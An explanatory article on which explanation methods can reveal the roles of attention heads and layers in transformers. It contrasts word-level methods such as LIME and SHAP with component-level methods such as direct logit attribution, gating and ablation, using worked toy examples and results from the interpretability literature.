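# Which Explanation Methods Can Reveal Attention Heads and Layers in Transformer Models

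## Heads, layers and what counts as revealing them

A transformer is a neural network that turns text into a prediction, such as the next word or a label like "positive". Nearly all current language models are transformers. The text passes through a stack of layers, each containing several units called attention heads. The prediction depends on all the layers and heads together.

Explanation methods are procedures for finding out why a trained model gave a particular answer. Input-level explanations score the words of the input, showing, for example, that "dull" in a film review pushed the model towards "negative". Component-level explanations score parts of the model or assign them roles. A component can be an attention head, an MLP block (the other main unit in a layer) or a whole layer. Both kinds are called explainability, and it is easy to mistake a result about words for a result about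 the model's components.

### From tokens to logits

A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding for each one. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is a standard test case in this field, each embedding has 768 numbers. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 in all. Researchers label heads by layer and head number, counting from zero, so 5.11 means layer 5, head 11.

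Each token position has a vector, called the residual stream, that passes up through the layers. It starts as the token's embedding, and every head and MLP block takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it.

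An attention head copies information from some positions to others. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head at position $i$ as

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O, \qquad a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, the four $W$ matrices are learned, and $d_h$ is the width of the head (64 in GPT-2 small). The vector $x_i W_Q$ is the query of the receiving position and $x_j W_K$ is the key of a possible source. The better they match, the larger the attention weight $a_{ij}$; the softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. The head then takes each source's value, $x_j W_V$, averages the values using those weights, and sends the result through the output matrix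 $W_O$ into the stream. Queries and keys therefore settle where the information comes from, while the value and output matrices settle what the head copies and in what form. A picture of attention weights covers only the "where". (The condition $j \le i$ holds for models like GPT-2, which use only the current and earlier tokens. BERT, a common basis for text classifiers, attends in both directions.)

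The MLP block works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original length. Elhage and colleagues say that MLP blocks contain two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters and that they made little progress in understanding them. Even a good account of a model's heads therefore leaves most of its parameters unexplained.

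Each layer consists of a set of heads followed by an MLP block. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the final vector into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. A sentiment classifier works the same way but has one logit per label. Many component-level methods are meant to explain the difference between two logits, such as "positive" minus "negative".

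### The final vector is a sum

Since every component adds to the stream and nothing overwrites it, the final vector is just the embedding plus everything that came after:

$$x_{\text{final}} = \text{embedding} + \sum_{\text{all heads}} \text{head output} + \sum_{\text{all MLP blocks}} \text{MLP output}$$

For GPT-2 small, the sum has 157 terms, leaving aside some constant bias terms: one embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. Each head has its own term, although a layer is usually described as joining the heads' results end to end and multiplying them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that splitting this matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's result by its block and adding the products gives exactly the same output.

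Component-level explanation is possible because the components add their outputs together rather than multiplying or overwriting one another's. The unembedding is linear, so it applies to each term of this sum separately and gives every head and MLP block its own contribution to each logit. Ferrando and colleagues call this calculation direct logit attribution.

A toy example, with invented numbers, will serve for all the methods. A small sentiment model reads "not good" and returns a positive-minus-negative score of −1.5, so it leans negative. The score breaks down as follows:

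| Source | Contribution to the score (invented) |
|---|---|
| Embedding | +0.2 |
| Head A | −1.5 |
| Head B | +0.4 |
| MLP block | −0.6 |
| Total | −1.5 |

Head A looks like the part that handles the negation, but the table lists only direct contributions to the score and doesn't test what happens when head A is removed. The MLP block takes its input from a stream that already contains head A's output, so some of its −0.6 may exist only because of head A. Removing head A would eliminate its direct contribution of −1.5 and might also change the MLP block's contribution. The table counts effects that pass through later components under those components, not under the one where they began.

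Layer normalisation also makes a head's contribution harder to measure. Before the unembedding, GPT-2 divides the final vector by its own standard deviation, which depends on every term in the sum. Direct logit attribution holds this divisor at the value it had in the actual run. The contributions then add up correctly, but they poorly predict the effect of removing one of them, since that would change the divisor too. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this error on 1,000 text sequences. For the heads of GPT-2 small, the gap between a head's attributed contribution to the correct token's logit and the effect of subtracting its output was 49% of the average effect size. They then fine-tuned the model to work with a fixed divisor, and the error fell to zero. Exact contributions are therefore available for GPT-2, but only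 in a modified version that predicts slightly worse. In unmodified models, a head's direct contribution is better treated as a rough estimate.

Some newer designs also change the plain sum. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) contrasts ordinary residual addition, where every update has a weight of one, with two alternatives: Attention Residuals, which give earlier outputs learned weights that vary with the content, and hyper-connections, which run several residual streams in parallel. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a language model that uses a form of hyper-connections. Its components still add their outputs, but learned matrices mix the streams at each layer, so later layers reweight a head's output before it reaches the logits. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and don't transfer directly to such models. Most of the evidence about heads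 comes from older, single-stream models.

### What to ask of a method

Whether a method can reveal heads and layers depends first on whether it scores words or components, and the mathematics alone does not determine which. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that both kinds of method use the same few techniques (perturbing something, taking gradients, fitting a linear approximation) and differ mainly in what they apply them to. For example, SHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among players, to score input features, while another method uses them to score neurons. Knowing that a tool uses Shapley values is therefore not enough to tell whether it can reveal anything about a head.

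It also matters whether the method only observes the model or intervenes on it. Direct logit attribution only observes, doing arithmetic on the activations (the numbers that components produced on this input). Ablation intervenes by removing a component's contribution. Kadem and Zheng (2026) argue in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that only intervention can separate heads that drive a behaviour from heads that merely correlate with it. They note that the architecture makes this convenient because an experimenter can switch off one head while the others keep working.

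Deleting a word and running the model again intervenes on the text rather than on particular heads. All the heads then recompute their outputs, so the change in the prediction doesn't show which heads were responsible for it. Many word scores don't support even a causal claim about the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of feature-scoring methods, classes most of these methods as measures of association relative to a reference distribution that the user has chosen.

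A method may also locate the part of the model that matters for an answer without showing what that part computes. In the toy example, the value −1.5 locates head A but doesn't show whether the head responds to negation in general, to the word "not", or to something else in "not good". Many heads in the literature are named for their function. *Attention heads of large language models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for example, lists "memory heads", which retrieve knowledge stored in the parameters, and "negative heads", which tilt yes-or-no answers towards no. Such names are claims about what a head computes, and a high importance score is not enough to support them.

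Finally, methods differ in whether they need the model's weights. *Explainability in transformer-based models* (Karimi and Rezaeian, 2026) separates model-agnostic methods, such as LIME and SHAP, from model-specific ones. Model-agnostic methods need only inputs and outputs, so they work on a model that a company offers solely as an online service. Inputs and outputs are not enough to reveal heads and layers, because observing a component requires its activations, and intervening on it requires changing them in the middle of a run. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes TransformerLens, an open-source library that lets researchers store, remove or replace activations in models such as the GPT-2 family. In practice, people outside the company that developed a model can do this only if its weights are public.

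### Four kinds of finding

Claims that a study "found" something in a head or layer can mean at least four things, and they need different evidence:

- Information is present: someone can recover it from the activations.
- Information is moved: a head carries it from one position to another.
- A component affects the output: changing the component changes the answer.
- A component performs a known function: it does the same describable job across many inputs.

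*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". Over 100,000 such sentences, the logit of the right name was on average 3.56 higher than the logit of the wrong one.

For the model to answer "Mary", the name must be present somewhere in the residual stream. Researchers usually test for this with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. But as Sawant and Krejčí stress, a successful probe does not show how the model uses the information, or whether it uses it at all.

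Attention weights gave the first evidence that information moves between positions. At the end of the sentence, a few heads in the late layers put an average attention weight of 0.59 on "Mary". These heads therefore probably carry the name to the final position, although the weights alone do not show what they copy from "Mary".

To find out which heads affected the answer, Wang and colleagues used path patching, a form of activation patching. They replaced each head's output with its output on a matching sentence containing three unrelated names, and let the replacement affect the logits only through the head's direct paths to them. Replacing head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference. Replacing 10.7 or 11.10 greatly increased it, so those two heads had been reducing the model's preference for the right answer. Both groups attend to the names, so an attention map would have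 put them in the same class. Distinguishing them required both the intervention and an examination of what the heads write.

Wang and colleagues suspected that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 copy whatever name they attend to, and they tested this separately from the sentence task. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP block, passed it through a head's value and output matrices as if the head attended to nothing else, and checked whether the same name was among the five highest logits. It was in more than 95% of cases for each of the three heads, against less than 20% for an average head. This is much stronger evidence of what the heads do than an importance score, because a head can matter to the answer without copying anything, so the hypothesis could have failed. They named the three "name mover heads". The test covered only names, so it doesn't show what these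 heads do on other kinds of text.

### Faithfulness and two tests for word scores

An explanation can be convincing but wrong, so Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish "plausibility", how convincing an explanation is to people, from "faithfulness", how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. The odd highlights would warn users of errors and help them make better decisions, but would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. On this view, human approval cannot measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies the model and will fail on some input.

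Two common tests for word scores come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each answer. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label on the full text $x$, and let $r$ be the words that the explanation scores highest. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \text{ without } r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r \text{ alone})$$

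Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability when the high-scored words are removed, and it should be large. Sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept, so a lower score is better, despite the name. In the toy example, a score of −1.5 corresponds to a probability of about 0.82 for "negative". If an explanation picks out "not", comprehensiveness is 0.82 minus the probability of "negative" for "good" alone, and sufficiency is 0.82 minus the probability of "negative" for "not" alone.

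DeYoung and colleagues ran both tests on a BERT-based classifier of film reviews, averaging over cut-offs from the top 1% to the top 50% of tokens:

| Source of the word scores | Agreement with human-marked evidence (higher is closer) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
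| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

On this dataset, the attention weights (from a single layer added on top of BERT, not from BERT's own heads) agreed best with the human annotators. LIME scored best on both faithfulness tests, even though it agreed with the annotators barely more than random scores did.

Both tests are imperfect. Removing words produces broken text of a kind that is rare in training data, so part of any drop may be due to the damage itself. The random row gives a sense of how much, since deleting arbitrary words also causes a drop. Scoring words one by one also assumes what Jacovi and Goldberg call linearity, that different parts of the input contribute independently. This assumption is false even for a phrase as simple as "not good", because the effect of "not" depends on the word after it.

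Both tests also change only the input. Two models with quite different heads could respond identically to every deletion, so the same word scores would pass or fail equally for both. One can apply the same idea to components by removing the heads that an explanation ranks highest and measuring the drop, but the independence problem remains. Kadem and Zheng describe two components that do the same job. Removing either one changes little, so each looks unimportant, but removing both does serious damage.

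## LIME and SHAP applied to the input text

LIME and SHAP are the best-known ways of scoring the words of an input. Both run the model many times on versions of the text with some words missing, then use the outputs to estimate how much each word contributed.

### LIME step by step

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It explains one prediction at a time by fitting a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour near that text. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out the default procedure:

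1. List the $d$ distinct words of the text. Each altered version is then a row of ones and zeros, with 1 for a word that stays and 0 for a word that goes.
2. Create 5,000 versions. For each, pick at random how many words to remove, and then which ones.
3. Run the model on every version and record its output, usually the probability of one class.
4. Give each version a weight according to how close it is to the original.
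5. Fit a linear model to the outputs using those weights. Each word's coefficient is its score.

The weight of a version with $s$ words removed is

$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{\left(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\right)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

where $\nu$, the bandwidth, is 0.25 by default. Removing half of the words gives a weight of about 0.5, and removing all of them gives about 0.0003.

The phrase "not good" shows how much the weights matter. Suppose the toy sentiment model returns a score of 0 for no words, −0.2 for "not", 2 for "good" and −1.5 for both, and that LIME samples these four versions equally often. With the default bandwidth, the empty version gets very little weight, so the linear model fits the other three almost perfectly. "Not" gets a coefficient of about −3.5, because removing it from the full phrase raises the score from −1.5 to 2. "Good" gets about −1.3, because removing it raises the score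 from −1.5 to −0.2. With a very large bandwidth, all four versions get equal weight, and the coefficients become −1.85 for "not" and +0.35 for "good", so "good" changes from a negative word to a positive one although the model is the same.

This happens with real text too. Mardaoui and Garreau plotted LIME's coefficient for the word "came" in one document and found it negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth.

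### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which replaces LIME's hand-picked weights with Shapley values, the credit-sharing rule from game theory. Here the words are the players and the model's output is the payoff. The value of word $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

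where $N$ is the set of all $n$ words and $v(S)$ is the output when only the words in $S$ are present. The bracket is the change from adding word $i$ to $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the words of $S$ come before $i$. A word's Shapley value is therefore its average effect when someone adds the words one at a time, over every possible order.

"Not good" has only two orders:

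| Order of adding the words | Change from "not" | Change from "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "good" | −0.2 − 0 = −0.2 | −1.5 − (−0.2) = −1.3 |
| "good", then "not" | −1.5 − 2 = −3.5 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Average | −1.85 | 0.35 |

The two values add up to −1.5, the score for the phrase. On its own, "not" scores −0.2 and "good" scores 2, a total of 1.8. The remaining −3.3 comes from combining the words, and the Shapley rule assigns half of it to each. The resulting value for "good", 0.35, does not show that the word raises the score on its own and lowers it after "not".

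Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that give each feature one additive score, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. The scores add up to the model's output (local accuracy), absent features get zero (missingness), and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes the same amount or more (consistency). LIME's default weights don't guarantee all three. In the toy example, LIME's linear model predicts a score of 3.3 for the empty text, while the real model returns 0.

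The proof takes $v$ as given, but a user has to decide what it means for a word to be absent. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the words in $S$, averaged over what the rest of the input might be. This is hard to compute for text, so implementations use something simpler. For example, *More Than Words* (2021) describes a version for transformer classifiers that drops the absent tokens and uses the output on an empty input as its baseline.

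### Kernel SHAP and TransSHAP

An exact calculation needs the output for every subset of words, which means $2^n$ runs, or more than a million for a 20-word sentence. Lundberg and Lee found a cheaper route through LIME's own procedure. They proved that a weighted linear regression returns the Shapley values if a version with $k$ of the $n$ words present has the weight

$$\pi(k) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}$$

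This method is called Kernel SHAP. For a ten-word text, a version with one word or nine words gets a weight of 0.1, and a version with five words gets about 0.0014. The empty and full texts get infinite weight, so the linear model must match both exactly. For "not good", this fixes the intercept at 0 and the sum of the coefficients at −1.5. Because the two single-word versions have equal weights, the fit misses each by 1.65, and the coefficients are again −1.85 and 0.35. For longer texts, Kernel SHAP fits the regression to a sample of the subsets, so the coefficients are estimates.

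LIME and Kernel SHAP are therefore closely related. Zhang and colleagues describe them and six other methods as ways of approximating a model near one input that differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure error. However, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a forerunner of the SHAP paper, reports that LIME's usual weights and the Shapley weights divide non-linear effects quite differently.

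Kernel SHAP is difficult to apply directly to transformers because it expects a table of numbers, while transformers split words into smaller tokens. *BERT meets Shapley* (Kokalj, Škrlj and colleagues, 2021) presents an adapter called TransSHAP, which splits a tweet into words and gives each a numerical index. Kernel SHAP masks some of the words, BERT's tokenizer converts the rest into tokens, and the classifier returns its probabilities to Kernel SHAP. In the paper's example of a negative tweet, "hate" pushed the prediction strongly towards the negative label and "lol" pushed it slightly away.

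Despite its name, TransSHAP uses nothing from inside the transformer. To evaluate it, Kokalj and colleagues showed 38 researchers and doctoral students three displays of the same example, and 54.3% preferred LIME's, 40.0% TransSHAP's and 5.7% SHAP's. These figures measure which chart people liked, not how faithful the explanations are to the model.

### Why word scores cannot identify heads

LIME's regression uses only the altered texts and the model's outputs on them. The Shapley formula uses only $v(S)$, which also comes from the model's outputs. If two models return the same output for every possible text, each method must therefore give both models the same explanation, however different the models are inside.

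Such pairs are easy to build. For example, suppose a transformer layer has two heads, A and B, and head A adds the vector $h$ to the residual stream.

- In model 1, head A writes $h$. Head B has an output matrix of zeros, so it writes nothing.
- In model 2, both heads have the query, key and value matrices of the original head A, and each has half of its output matrix. Each head therefore writes $\tfrac{1}{2}h$.

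Everything else is identical. The stream receives the sum of the heads' outputs, and

$$h + 0 = \tfrac{1}{2}h + \tfrac{1}{2}h$$

Every later component gets the same input in both models, so the logits agree for every text. If $h$ directly contributes −1.5 to the score for "not good", the comparison looks like this:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of "not" | −1.85 | −1.85 |
| Shapley value of "good" | 0.35 | 0.35 |
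| Direct contribution of head A | −1.5 | −0.75 |
| Direct contribution of head B | 0 | −0.75 |

Removing head B changes nothing in model 1 but takes away half of $h$ in model 2. Sampling outputs cannot reveal this difference, because the two models give the same output for every possible text. Two LIME runs may disagree slightly because they drew different random versions of the text, but this can also happen with two runs on a single model.

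The argument applies to any method that only changes the text and reads the output, but not to Shapley values of heads, which require running the model with heads switched off.

Even one artificial pair of exact twins like these is enough to show that word scores don't determine what the heads do. There are also reasons to expect something similar in trained models. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that a network with more parameters than it needs may have several parameter settings that compute the same function, and that training can end at any of them.

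Sundararajan and colleagues argue that every method for scoring inputs should give equal explanations to equal functions, a property they call implementation invariance. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) says that without this property, the scores may reflect unimportant details of a model's structure. How heads A and B divide the work is unimportant to someone who wants to know which words mattered, but it is what someone studying the heads needs to find out.

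### LIME, gradients and attention in a one-layer model

For a simple enough model, one can work out exactly how the heads enter a word score. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, did this for a text classifier with a single attention layer of $K$ heads, whose outputs the model averages to get a score. It has no MLP block and no residual stream. For long texts without repeated words, and with a large bandwidth, LIME's coefficient for the word at position $t$ is approximately

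$$\beta_t \approx \frac{3}{2K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} w^{(i)} \cdot \left(\alpha_t^{(i)} v_t^{(i)} - \tilde\alpha_t^{(i)} \tilde v_t^{(i)}\right)$$

Here $\alpha_t^{(i)}$ is head $i$'s attention weight on the word, $v_t^{(i)}$ is the word's value vector, and $w^{(i)}$ holds the final weights that turn the head's output into a score. A tilde marks the same quantities for the "unknown word" token that LIME puts in the word's place. The heads appear only inside a sum, so LIME returns only their total.

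The gradient of the score with respect to the word's embedding is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \alpha_t^{(i)}\left[W_V^{(i)} w^{(i)} + \frac{w^{(i)}\cdot\left(v_t^{(i)} - \bar v^{(i)}\right)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\, W_K^{(i)} q^{(i)}\right]$$

where $\bar v^{(i)}$ is the head's attention-weighted average value and $q^{(i)}$ is the query of the position that makes the classification. The first term in the bracket is the effect of changing what the head copies from the word. The second is the effect of changing how much attention the word gets. This too is a sum over heads.

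Attention-based word scores usually take the average or the maximum of $\alpha_t^{(i)}$ over the heads. They leave out the value vectors and the final weights, and they can never be negative. A word can therefore have a high attention weight even when $w^{(i)} \cdot v_t^{(i)} = 0$, in which case the head passes on nothing from that word that affects the model's score. In one review that Lopardo and colleagues examined, every method gave "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and gradient-times-input marked it as negative. The average and maximum attention scores both ranked "popular" first.

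Lopardo and colleagues conclude that LIME and gradients give more useful word scores than attention weights do. Their formula for LIME closely matched actual runs on a 99-token review, but they warn that approximation errors could build up over several layers. The result is therefore better evidence about how the methods differ in principle than about their accuracy on BERT.

Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's scores are linear for any model, meaning that the scores for a sum of two functions are the sum of their scores. In principle, one could run LIME separately on each head's direct contribution to the logit and get word scores for each head. This would require recording each head's output, whereas LIME was designed to work without access to a model's internals.

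### Texts with missing words

Broken text can distort LIME and SHAP scores, as well as comprehensiveness and sufficiency, because such text is rare in the model's training data.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give an example in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify the sentiment of single words, then explains a prediction by replacing the word with BERT's mask token and comparing the two scores. The mask never appeared in the sentiment training data, so the model's response to it depends largely on factors such as the random starting weights. Part of the explanation therefore reflects those factors instead of what the model learned about sentiment.

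The method of removing words also matters. Hase and colleagues removed random words from film reviews and sentence pairs in five ways and measured the loss of accuracy in BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa. Using the mask token or blocking all attention to the removed words reduced accuracy least. On film reviews, replacing BERT's embeddings with zeros reduced accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using the mask token. Deleting the words, a common choice with LIME, reduced RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than blocking attention.

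Their remedy is to include texts with missing words in training. This improved accuracy on such texts by up to 22.9 points and lowered accuracy on complete texts by 0.7 points on average. It also reduced some comprehensiveness scores by as much as 24 points, which suggests that a good score can partly reflect the model's reaction to unfamiliar input. The remedy doesn't help someone who has to explain a model they cannot retrain.

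*LIME-LLM* (2026) describes a method that replaces words instead of removing them, using a language model to fill the gaps with fluent text. The method improved on ordinary LIME by 34–135% in ROC-AUC, a measure of how well scores rank the important words above the rest. However, replacing "good" with "terrible" tests the difference between the two words rather than the effect of removing "good". The method also still uses only inputs and outputs, so more fluent text doesn't help it distinguish model 1 from model 2.

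### Sampling noise and the number of queries

LIME draws its altered texts at random, so its scores can vary from run to run. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the scores converge to fixed values as the sample grows. However, the sample size their theorem requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and includes the factor $e^{10/\nu^2}$, which is $e^{160}$ at the default bandwidth. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a sample of 5,000. In experiments, however, the scores stayed close to the theoretical values over 100 runs on a small decision tree and a linear model, with reviews of about 30 distinct words. Because these models are so simple, the result doesn't show how stable LIME is on transformers.

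Some instability comes from the model being explained. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) scores words by removing them one at a time and examines how the scores change when the input text varies slightly. The overlap between the five top-scored words before and after the variation, where 1 means no change, averaged about 0.6 for BERT and RoBERTa and 0.85 to 0.89 for four larger language models. For BERT on film reviews, LIME was less stable than removing one word at a time.

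When a language model chooses its words at random, the same input can produce different outputs, which adds another source of noise. *llmSHAP* (2025) points out that some of the guarantees behind Shapley values can then fail. It averages several outputs for each subset of words, which requires more runs.

Applying LIME and SHAP to the input text already takes many model calls. Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a blog post in defence of SHAP, estimates that Shapley values need at least a couple of hundred calls to explain a single output token, so a six-token answer takes more than a thousand. Hase and colleagues allowed each method about 1,000 model runs per explanation. On sufficiency, LIME did worse in nine of ten comparisons than a random search that tried many sets of words and kept the best. The comparison somewhat favoured the random search, because it optimised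 the test score directly and LIME did not.

### When word scores are enough

Many users don't need to know about attention heads. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class. A list of words was enough to show that the classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset. In another experiment, people without expertise in machine learning used LIME's explanations to pick which of two classifiers would work better on new data.

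Word scores from these methods also compare well with the alternatives. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) reports that SHAP and a closely related Shapley method did consistently well on text classification, while methods based only on attention did notably worse. In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) tested 13 existing methods against words that people had marked as important in film reviews. LIME's F1 score, which accounts for both missed words and false alarms, was 0.347, close to the best of the 13, 0.350. A new method trained to imitate such annotations reached 0.398. Agreement with people tests plausibility, but it doesn't establish that BERT relied on those words.

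LIME and SHAP are model-agnostic, so they also work on models accessed through an online service. They work best when the service returns probabilities, but Mindful Modeler notes that some closed models return none. With those models, a user can record only whether the answer changes. If removing a word lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.9 to 0.6, the answer is still "negative", so that run shows no effect from removing the word.

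## Switching off heads and layers to score them

LIME and Shapley values need a list of things to switch on and off and an output to record. Those things can be attention heads instead of words, and the same calculations then give each head a score.

### A gate on each head

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiplied the output of each head $h$ by a gate $\xi_h$:

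$$\text{attention output} = \sum_h \xi_h \,\text{head}_h(x), \qquad \xi_h \in \{0, 1\}$$

A gate of 1 leaves the head's output unchanged, and a gate of 0 stops the head from adding anything to the residual stream. An experimenter can keep the text fixed and vary the gates. MLP blocks and whole layers can have gates too.

Gates can distinguish the two artificial models that no word score can tell apart, because closing head B's gate changes the output only in model 2, where both heads contribute to the output.

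Gates can also be negative. In *From Concepts to Components*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025) picked the five heads of a small Gemma model whose outputs best matched a vector representing "French". They set the gates of these heads to −1, which reverses the sign of their outputs. The share of 3,188 French questions that the model answered in French fell from 85.35% to 1.66%.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

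A closed gate writes zeros, but later components may never have received zeros from that head during training. A more general gate writes a replacement $r_h$ when it closes:

$$\xi_h\,\text{head}_h(x) + (1-\xi_h)\,r_h$$

The usual replacements rest on different assumptions:

- Zero ablation sets $r_h$ to zero, on the assumption that zero carries no information.
- Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a set of reference texts. It assumes that the average is neutral and that the reference texts suit the task.
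- Resample ablation uses the head's output on another text, drawn at random. It assumes that this output is irrelevant to the original text, and the result varies with the draw.

Suppose a head outputs 9 for texts with a negation and 11 for all others, and the two kinds of text are equally common (the numbers are invented). Zero ablation changes the output by 9 or 11, although only the difference of 2 relates to negation. Mean ablation replaces the output with 10, which removes the distinction with a change of only 1, but the head never outputs 10 on a real text. Resample ablation always uses a value the head outputs on real texts, but half the time it is the value for the other kind of text. A text without a negation may then get the signal for one, which conflicts with the outputs of the other heads.

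*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads in reasoning models, treats a large drop in performance under zero ablation only as evidence that the model needs the head, not as an accurate measure of the head's role in the mechanism. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that a cut-down model had to keep more components to perform well when zeros, rather than averages, replaced the missing ones.

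Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage. "Deletion" is the loss of information that the component carried about the text. "Spoofing" is the harm done by the replacement, which can make the model treat the text as a different one or put it into a state that never occurred in training. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least damage:

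$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\bigl(M(x;\, \text{component output} = a),\; M(x)\bigr)$$

$M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the ablated model's prediction departs from it. A constant contains no information about the text, so deletion is complete with any constant. If zero ablation does more damage than ablation with $a^*$, the extra damage must come from spoofing.

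Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 small with the sentences about Mary and John. They compared each ranking of components with the one from counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on a matching sentence with different names.

| Replacement | Damage under optimal ablation as a share of damage under this method (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
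|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

Spoofing caused almost nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation for the median component. However, optimal ablation needs a separate optimisation for each task, and even the best constant may cause a little spoofing.

### The head-removal studies of 2019

Michel and colleagues used zero ablation on a translation model and on BERT. The translation model's encoder, which processes the source sentence, had 96 self-attention heads. They removed these one at a time and measured the effect with BLEU, which compares a translation with a human one. The intact model scored 36.05. Only eight removals caused a statistically significant change in the score, and four of those raised it.

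Reducing a single layer to its best head also did little harm in most layers of the translation model, but in the last layer connecting the decoder to the encoder it lowered the score by 13.56 BLEU points. Across the whole network, removing the least important heads first eliminated about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's without noticeable loss. Removing more made performance fall sharply, even though most heads were dispensable individually.

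Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, learned the gates instead of testing them one by one. They continued training an English–Russian translation model with a penalty on the expected number of open gates, which pushed each gate to open or close fully. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU by only 0.15. On film subtitles, an easier task, removing all but four heads lowered BLEU by 0.25.

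Heads with recognisable functions tended to be pruned last. Some attended to the neighbouring word, some followed grammatical relations such as verb to object, and one attended to the rarest words in the sentence. However, the encoder's other parameters kept changing during pruning, so the remaining heads could have taken over functions of the removed ones. The experiment therefore shows how few heads are enough after retraining. Michel and colleagues left the parameters fixed, so their results are better evidence about the original model.

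### Two heads that can replace each other

Suppose a model scores 1 if head A, head B, or both are on, and 0 if both are off. Removing one head at a time gives each head an importance score of 0, although the model fails when both are removed.

The Shapley value averages each head's contribution over both orders of switching the heads on. Whichever of A and B comes first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each head's average is therefore 0.5, and the two values add up to the model's score.

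But Shapley values don't show that the heads are interchangeable. Two other arrangements give the same values:

| Arrangement | Score with A alone | Score with B alone | Score with both | Loss from removing A | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Each head does half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both heads are necessary | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

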